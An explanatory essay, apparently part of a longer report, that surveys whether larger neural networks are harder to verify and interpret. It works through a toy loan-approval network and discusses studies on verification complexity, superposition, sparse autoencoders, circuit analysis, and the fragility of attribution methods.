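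The inputs would also be an obstacle for a lender, because the method needs a mathematical formula for their distribution. Such formulas exist for Gaussian noise and for some games and simulations, but nobody has one for loan applicants.

Averaging a trained network's behaviour over unrealistic inputs can be badly misleading. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly the outputs of trained image classifiers respond to tiny changes in the input. They took these measurements along closed loops through the space of possible images, some passing through real training images and some through random noise. The outputs were much steadier near the training images than elsewhere. An average over Gaussian noise would therefore mostly describe a network's erratic behaviour on random inputs, even if the network is predictable on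 realistic ones.

Some neural networks have built-in randomness, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (Ziyin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that as trained networks of this kind get wider, the variance of their outputs on the training inputs falls to zero. A wide layer can hold many noisy copies of the same signal, and the next layer can average them. Training favors this averaging because variance adds to the squared error.

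The proof assumes that the network can fit its training data perfectly and that training finds the best possible weights. It doesn't cover new inputs. It also concerns noise inside a single network, not the differences between trained copies that Summers and Dinneen measured.

### Proving that something never happens

Formal verification gives up on averages and tries to prove a statement about every input in a specified range. For the lender's original network, one such statement is that it approves everyone with an income between 3 and 4 and a debt between 0 and 2 (in units of £10,000). The proof takes two steps:

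- The first unit, income − debt, is at least 3 − 2 = 1.
- The second unit, 2 × debt − income, is at most 4 − 3 = 1.

The score is therefore at least 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is above zero. This bound holds for infinitely many possible applicants, more than any amount of testing could cover.

The guarantee applies only to the stated property and the stated range. It doesn't show whether approving these people is a good idea, or what happens to someone with a debt of 2.1. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results.

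Bounding each unit separately works well for the lender because the worst case for both units is the same applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 2. In a larger network, different units have their worst cases at different inputs. The combined bound then describes an applicant who can't exist, and it gets looser with every layer, so it may fail to prove a true statement.

An exact method has to deal with the ReLUs case by case. Once the method fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But k undecided units have up to 2^k combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Novak and colleagues cite earlier work in which the upper limit on the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. This suggests that adding depth can make the exact problem harder than adding width does, although a trained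 network may have far fewer regions than the limit allows.

Clever algorithms can skip most combinations, but probably not in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The proof builds logic out of ReLUs. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and max(0, a + b + c − 2) is 1 only when all three are. With enough of these, a network can represent any logic puzzle, and it can output 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

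Verification tools can handle networks much larger than the one in *Reluplex*, which had 300 hidden units and gave collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Networks in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition have ranged from a few thousand parameters to about 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. VGG-16's parameter count overstates what the tools can do, because some of the problems set for it allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. The largest Llama 3 model has about 3,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16. It is also hard to specify what to prove about a language model, since nobody has a formal definition of a misleading answer.

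### Are explanations hard to compute too?

The questions a refused applicant might ask are closely related to verification. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared how hard these questions are to answer for three kinds of model with only yes-or-no inputs: linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off; decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; and ReLU networks.

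| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k features that guarantees it? | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a "yes" is quick to check but may be slow to find. For a coNP-complete question, a "no" is quick to check, because one counterexample is enough, but may be slow to find. The last entry in the table is probably harder than both, since even checking a proposed set of features means solving the coNP-complete question above it.

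Networks are therefore harder to explain than simpler models in a precise sense. Which of the simpler models is harder to explain depends on the question. Decision diagrams are harder than linear models for the last question in the table, but linear models are harder when the question is how many ways of filling in the missing features would lead to approval.

Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths on the first question, treating the number of changes as small. They placed the question at higher levels of a hierarchy of increasingly hard problems for deeper networks. This fits the intuition that deeper networks are harder to explain, but it relies on the widely held but unproven belief that the levels really do differ in difficulty. It also takes several extra layers to move a network up a level, so the result doesn't show that every added layer makes explanation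 harder.

These are all worst-case results. They show that some networks and inputs, which the proofs construct from logic puzzles, are hard, but not that a typical credit model is. If a model uses 20 yes-or-no features, there are only 1,350 ways to change one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all in moments. With 1,000 features and exactly ten changes, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, which is too many to try one by one, so the choice of method matters.

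Trained networks may well be easier to analyse around realistic inputs than in the worst case. Novak and colleagues found that fewer units switched on or off near training images than far from them, which should leave a verification tool with fewer combinations to check. This may make small changes to ordinary applications easier to check, but it doesn't help with unusual ones. No one has proved that typical trained networks are easy to analyse. For the largest models, researchers mostly look for partial explanations, such as the circuits that produce a particular behaviour.

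## Are the internal mechanisms of larger networks harder to trace?

An engineer only has to look at two hidden units to explain how the lender's network produced a refusal. The feed-forward layers of the largest Llama 3 model contain about 6.7 million hidden units, and nobody has a list of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such components do and how they combine to produce an output. Single components seem harder to interpret in larger language models, but the evidence is more mixed for circuits, the groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

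### More features than units

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so engineers can't simply label each neuron with one feature. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this overlap to a model's limited number of neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, features are directions in a layer's activations, and a layer has room for more of these directions than it has neurons.

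Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the two activations are 1 and 0. To measure a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so all three readings are correct. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The readings for A and B are then half their true strength, and the reading for C is correctly zero. If all three are present, their contributions to the activations cancel out, and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

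An engineer who studied only the first unit would see its activation rise with A and fall with B or C, and would struggle to say what the unit represents. The network still represents all three features, but only as combinations of units.

Width makes superposition much easier. Two random directions in a layer of width n typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is less than 1% at the width of the largest Llama 3 model. Such a layer could store far more features than it has units, with little interference between them. A larger network could instead use its extra units to give each feature its own unit. The theory doesn't predict which happens, because a network trained on more data also has more features to store.

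### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with people. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then picked which of two new pictures activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

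The experiment covered nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units at random from each model and showed each unit to 30 people. People's average score was around 80% for all nine models, and most differences between models weren't statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The models' accuracy at classifying pictures ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models weren't easier to interpret.

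Two of the comparisons each come close to isolating one dimension of scale. WideResNet-50 has as many layers as ResNet-50, but they are wider. Another version of ResNet-50 was trained on 400 million pictures instead of about 1 million, though it also learned a different task, matching pictures to captions. Neither the extra width nor the extra data made a meaningful practical difference.

The 80% average also overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures, at the 99th percentile, people's accuracy dropped sharply. They tested this on only two of the models, but it suggests that people had learned what activates a unit most strongly but not how it responds to most pictures.

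The test also assumes that each feature corresponds to a single unit. If superposition is common, a model could have very clear features and still score badly on the test. So the study is good evidence that larger image models don't have more readable units, but weaker evidence about whether their features are readable.

### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the feed-forward layers of the largest Llama 3 model would cost about $24 million.

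OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, uses GPT-4 instead of people to interpret neurons. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

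OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Most descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the experiment (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), reports that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew, and that within a model they fell from earlier layers to later ones. OpenAI suggests that the two findings may be connected, because later layers are harder to explain. That would make depth the cause, but comparing models that differ in both depth and width can't confirm it.

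Some of the low scores are due to the method rather than the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote them. High scores can also mislead. The research group EleutherAI points out that if a neuron responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, the broad description "the word stop" could still score highly, even though it would be wrong about most sentences containing the word. Even a description that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's answers.

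Another experiment supports the superposition hypothesis. OpenAI searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, on a version of the score that includes many passages where the neuron is highly active.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions systematically. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₙ, and rewrites each set of activations x as a combination of a few of them:

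x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with at most k of the strengths f above zero

In the layer with two units, a good dictionary would contain A, B and C. Given the activations 1 and 0, the autoencoder would assign a strength of 1 to A and 0 to B and C. Researchers then try to name each direction from the inputs that activate it.

By mid-2024, this worked on models with billions of parameters, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount in their survey of the field. But the rewritten activations never match the originals exactly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a curve to the error for autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations. With k set to 32, the formula becomes roughly

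error = 1.49/n^0.163 + 0.20

where n is the number of directions in the dictionary. This has the same form as the scaling law for loss. Going from 1 million directions to 16 million reduces the error from about 0.36 to 0.30, but the formula implies that no dictionary of any size would get it below 0.20. Allowing 128 active directions instead of 32 lowers that limit only to about 0.18.

The same study also found that, with k fixed, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary helped less. This is fairly direct evidence that activations become harder to break down as models grow. Part of the reason may be that larger models use more features per token, so a fixed k is more restrictive.

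*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the part of a network's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones, so the missing part isn't just rare features that a slightly larger autoencoder would pick up. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error from the original activations with a simple linear formula, and its size even better. An engineer can therefore often tell when an autoencoder's account of an output will be poor, without knowing what is missing. The half that the formula couldn't predict may be a different kind of error. It shrank only very slightly when they searched harder for the best combination of directions, and somewhat more when they also used the autoencoder's results from an earlier layer.

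The dictionary isn't unique either. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including directions that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when someone retrains the autoencoder with a new seed. So two engineers could describe the same credit decision by the same model in terms of different features.

### Ablation and patching

After naming a component or feature, researchers still need to test whether the output depends on it. They can ablate it, usually by setting its activation to zero, or patch it, which means replacing its activation with the one it has on a different input.

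These methods can give different answers even in the lender's network. The applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scores 1 and is approved, but would score −3 with a debt of 3. The table shows how changing one hidden unit affects the approved applicant's score.

| Change | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the second unit to zero | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy the second unit from the applicant with a debt of 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
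| Copy the first unit from the applicant with a debt of 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ablation suggests that the second unit barely matters, since the network approves the applicant with or without it. Patching shows that each unit accounts for half of the four-point difference between the two applicants, and that patching either one alone turns the approval into a refusal. Patching therefore explains why two applicants got different results, but the explanation depends on which applicant the engineer picks for the comparison.

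In a deeper network, a component can affect the output directly or through later components. When an engineer removes a component to test its importance, later components sometimes make up for the loss, so an important component can look unimportant.

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the network. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with activations from a misleading input and check whether the model still gives the right answer. One standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In the misleading version, Mary gives the drink.

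### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Most early circuit studies used small models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) tried the same methods on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how the model outputs the letter of the correct answer (A, B, C or D) to an MMLU question once it has identified that answer.

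Lieberum and colleagues couldn't have studied how a model picks the letter of the right answer in a smaller model from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% of multiple-choice questions right when it had to give a letter, about what guessing would achieve, and 32% when they scored it on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% and 65% on the same two measures. Some circuits may exist only in large models.

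A transformer's final scores are close to a simple sum of contributions from all its attention heads and feed-forward layers, so researchers can measure how much each component contributes directly to each answer letter's score in a single run. On multiple-choice questions, 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) supplied 80% of the direct contribution to the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to the letter that was right for the first question.

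The methods for finding components worked at this size, but explaining what the components do was harder. Lieberum and colleagues studied the "correct letter" heads, which draw information from the position of the right letter and raise that letter's score. They could reduce the signals these heads use to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance, and they suspected that the signals represent something like "the second item in the list".

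The heads seem to combine general information about position with something specific to the letters A to D. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the simplified signals recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads hardly contributed, and Chinchilla itself did badly. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller total effect, which the study doesn't explain.

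The study did not cover how the model determines which answer is right. For a lender, this would be like tracing how a model turns a decision into the word "refused" without learning the reasons for that decision.

### The same method with different parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit found in one model helps in understanding another. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were completing the sentence about John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

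In the names task, models with 160 million parameters or more used much the same method. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The details differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of repetition-detecting head.

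The method also stayed the same during training, but the heads that carried it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. A description of the method would have stayed correct throughout, but an explanation that named this head would have become wrong without any visible change in the model's answers.

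The components for these tasks also appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The name-copying heads, for instance, appeared after between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training. At least for tasks this simple, the amount of training data therefore predicts when such a circuit forms better than the number of parameters does.

Circuits had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. With only about six model sizes, correlations of 0.6 or 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The total number of components also rises with model size, so a larger circuit may still be a smaller share of the model. But the components that made up a circuit changed less during training in larger models, so an explanation in terms of particular heads stays accurate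 for longer.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may show different trends. All the Pythia models were also trained on the same data, which may be one reason their circuits are so similar.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead trained a more readable substitute for a model's feed-forward layers, built from sparse features like those of an autoencoder. Barez and colleagues class this as circuit discovery with a replacement model. For one prompt, an attribution graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced its answer. This gives an account of a single output, which is closer to what a refused applicant would want than an account of a whole task.

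The Anthropic researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own assessment, and it doesn't show whether the share would be higher for a smaller model. The graphs also describe a substitute that differs from the original model, so a clear graph can still omit part of the original's calculation.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

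*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that how hard a model's circuits are to isolate depends more on the design of its attention heads than on its number of parameters. The paper disputes the common view, for which it cites Anthropic's work, that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

An attention head compares a query with a key at each earlier position in the text and copies information, called a value, from the positions that match. Every head in the Pythia models has its own keys and values, while the Qwen2.5 models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share one set.

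Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time in three models from each family, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80% of its performance on a task. The tasks were the names task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The fact column below includes only facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

| Model | Attention heads | Removed: names | Removed: repeated sequence | Removed: facts |
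|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models needed far fewer removals for facts and repeated sequences, whatever their size. (The paper's text gives eight removals for facts in the smallest model, but its table gives one.) Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped-query attention, including most of those in commercial use, may be much easier to analyse than people assume.

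The comparison can't establish that attention design is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training methods and how they split text into tokens. The fact task's prompts were also formatted differently for each family. Separating these explanations would require two models that differ only in their attention design.

The removals may not be equal either. The paper isn't clear about whether one removal in a Qwen2.5 model disables a single head or a shared set of keys and values, which would affect six or seven heads at once. It names head 7 in a layer with only two shared sets, which must refer to a single head, but elsewhere it attributes the damage to one shared set. It also reports the same result, a 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5 1.5B, for removing one shared set and for removing every head in the layer.

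If each removal disabled a whole group of heads, the six removals that Qwen2.5 7B needed for repeated sequences would amount to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. On names, the Qwen2.5 models would need six or seven heads and the Pythia models two to five. Facts would be the only task on which Qwen2.5 still needed fewer heads, with seven in Qwen2.5 7B compared with 93 in Pythia 6.9B.

Even that difference depends on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the number of removals in Pythia fell from 135 in the smallest model to 36 and then to 4 in the largest. By that measure, Pythia's circuit became more concentrated with size, and in the 6.9B model it is almost as concentrated as the one in Qwen2.5 7B.

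The location of the critical heads raises another doubt. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for both names and facts were in layer 0, the first layer, which feeds all the later ones. Removing a head there could ruin the model's output on almost any task, in which case the experiment has found a part that the whole model relies on, not a circuit for recalling facts. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer caused no harm, but that doesn't show whether removing the layer-0 head causes general damage. A better check would be to remove the layer-0 head and measure the model's loss on ordinary text.

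The results do support the weaker claim that the number of heads a task depends on doesn't rise steadily with size. In Pythia, the number first fell, then rose only from 2 to 3 for names but from 50 to 93 for the shared facts. As a share of all heads, it fell from 13% to 9% for the shared facts between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and from about 6% to 3% for repeated sequences. But a count of heads measures how concentrated a mechanism is, not how easy it is to understand. Lieberum and colleagues had a short list of heads in Chinchilla and still couldn't fully explain them.

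### Do networks become readable again as they improve?

Another possibility is that interpretability falls at first and then recovers. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah drew a curve of this shape for a talk around 2017. On his curve, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they can't represent the right concepts and rely on a jumble of rough substitutes. This low point is called the "valley of confused abstractions". Even stronger models are clearer because they learn the concepts that people use. The curve falls again for models so capable that their concepts are unfamiliar to people.

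In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah calls the curve a vague intuition and lists the observations behind it. A model with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet, a larger image model, has quite a few interpretable neurons, and InceptionV1 has more. He didn't measure this systematically, and he offers other possible explanations, such as the smaller models memorising too much of their training data or the later ones happening to use less superposition.

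InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the oldest model Zimmermann and colleagues tested. Their results therefore start where Olah's list ends, and they found no further improvement over the next decade of image models. They didn't test anything weaker than GoogLeNet, so the earlier recovery could still be real.

Language models fit the curve less well. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Chinchilla study, objects in the same discussion that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The falling scores for neuron descriptions and the growing error of sparse autoencoders also suggest a steady decline in interpretability. Someone who believes in the valley can reply that today's language models haven't reached the far side yet, which is hard to refute because the conjecture includes no threshold for how capable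 a model must be before it becomes clearer.

The answer also depends on whether one measures the share or the number of a model's abilities that people can explain. One commenter suggests that the share may keep falling while the number rises. For example, researchers could partly explain an ability of Chinchilla that its smaller versions lacked. But for someone who needs an explanation of one particular decision, the share is what matters.

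### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also build networks to be easier to trace. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next step. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to be exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections to follow.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse and dense models with similar loss on a set of simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only a circuit's components from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

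A sparse model needs to be larger than a dense one to be equally capable. Making sparse models larger improves the trade-off between sparsity and capability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still an unsolved problem, and the largest Llama 3 model has thousands of times as many. One workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. An engineer could then study the sparse model to learn about the dense one, if the translation is accurate.

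A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines individual weights. In a dense model, one weight can play different roles in many circuits, so it has no single meaning. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. The dense models included Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, so weights can be this hard to interpret even in a small network.

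## Can an output be traced to the parts of the input that caused it?

A refused applicant wants to know which parts of her application led to the refusal, which a list of attention heads can't show. Input attribution is meant to show this by scoring each part of the input, but the main methods give conflicting scores even for the lender's network.

### Scoring income and debt

For the approved applicant, with an income of 3, a debt of 2 and a score of 1, the gradient is 3 for income and −4 for debt. These values hold only for small changes, because the second hidden unit switches off once her debt falls below 1.5.

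Integrated gradients covers larger changes by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. If x is the applicant and b is the baseline,

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for i on the straight line from b to x

With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, both hidden units stay on along the whole line. The contributions are 3 × 3 = 9 for income and 2 × (−4) = −8 for debt. They add up to 1, the difference between her score and the baseline's score of 0.

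A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network around one input. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear function to the results. If the copies keep her income at 3 and have debts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fitted line falls by 2.9 points per unit of debt. If the debts are all between 1.5 and 3, it falls by 4 points per unit. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) lists this dependence on the altered copies among LIME's main limitations.

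Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always ½. The lender's network gives these values:

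| Inputs with the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| income only | 6 |
| debt only | −4 |
| both | 1 |

- Income: ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−4)) = 5.5
- Debt: ½ × (−4 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 6) = −4.5

These also add up to 1, but debt now contributes −4.5 instead of −8, with the same baseline.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the method. If the baseline is an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 2, the Shapley values are 3 for income and 0 for debt. The value for debt is 0 because both applicants owe the same amount, even though one more unit of debt would turn her approval into a refusal.

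### Two to the power of 1,000

An exact Shapley calculation runs the network once for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. That means about a million runs for 20 inputs and about 10^301 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. For the same input, a larger network needs no more runs, but each run takes more computation.

Researchers can compute exact Shapley values quickly for some simpler models. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, for example, uses a method that does this for models built from decision trees. For neural networks, researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of the possible sets of input features.

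Researchers can also score sentences instead of tokens. A prompt with eight sentences has only 256 possible subsets of sentences, and removing one sentence at a time takes nine runs, including one on the full prompt. But removing one at a time can miss information that appears twice. If two sentences both mention an applicant's bankruptcy, removing either one alone may not change the output, in which case both would get a score of zero.

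### Gradients in deep networks

Gradients take much less computation, since a single backward pass gives the gradient for every part of the input. But in deep networks, the gradient at one input can be a poor guide to the gradient at another. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proved that in ReLU networks with random weights and L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L.

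The gradient is a sum over paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is on. In the proof, each of the two inputs switches on half the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Half the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other, so the fraction of contributing paths that the inputs share halves with each layer. After ten layers, they share about one in a thousand.

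A skip connection slows this loss of correlation by adding a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. The bypass is the same for both inputs, and only the route through the weights loses half its overlap. The correlation after L layers is then (3/4)^L, or 5.6% after ten layers. It falls more slowly still, roughly as 1/√L, if the network also has batch normalisation, which keeps each unit's activations in a standard range. For a 100-layer network of this kind, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated correlations of 0.1 to 0.7, depending on how much weight each layer has relative to the bypass.

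They also plotted the gradients of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced values. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the plot looked like random noise. Every layer had 200 units, so this is one of the few results that isolate the effect of depth from that of width.

However, this finding applies only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Novak and colleagues found that trained classifiers respond more steadily near their training images, which suggests the same. Transformers also have skip connections throughout, so the rapid decay in plain networks is probably a poor guide to their gradients.

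### The same prediction with a different explanation

Explanations of a trained network's outputs can still differ greatly between nearly identical inputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 photographs that a small image classifier had labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by an amount too small for people to notice. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, whether importance was measured with gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the explanations changed much less, so neighbouring pixels probably replaced some of those that dropped out.

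Deliberate changes to the input distorted explanations more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph of a truck so that the explanation highlighted a cloud above the truck, though the network still recognised the truck.

They argue that this happens partly because images have so many inputs. Their example is a model that computes a weighted sum w·x and passes it through a curved function g. If the input changes by δ, every importance score changes by a proportion of about

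(w·δ) × g″/g′

where g′ is the slope of g and g″ is how fast that slope changes. An attacker can move every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, then w·δ is ε√d for d inputs. That is about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and 387ε for a photograph with 150,000. In line with this, explanations were more robust on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although the two networks also differed. The argument concerns the size of the input, not the depth or width of the network.

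Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network's sensitivity changes between the two images. The gradient correctly describes the network at both, so they don't blame the attribution methods.

Retraining also changes explanations. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and were trained on the same data with different seeds. The networks all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. A doctor using the maps to find which part of a heartbeat matters could reach a different conclusion after each retraining.

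### Does the explanation depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attributions reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. An attribution that reflects what the network learned should change as the trained weights are replaced.

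Gradients changed as layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same pictures throughout. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The outline stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar-looking images.

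*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and passed the test. The method may therefore have failed the original test partly because those pictures had only one object worth highlighting.

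People can also misread a map that does depend on the network. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at such maps and judged whether a network relied more on a picture or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It covers methods with two properties:

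- Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function.

Both Shapley values and integrated gradients have these properties. Two credit models that use only debt illustrate the problem. The baseline debt is 0, and the applicant owes 2.

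| Debt | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

Any complete method gives debt a contribution of 3 − 5 = −2 in both models. But repaying one unit would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B, so she can't tell from the contribution which model is scoring her.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two behaviours someone might want to tell apart near a given input, so in the worst case a test that relies only on the contribution does no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions. Fairly small ReLU networks meet the last condition, so the problem isn't limited to very deep or wide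 networks.

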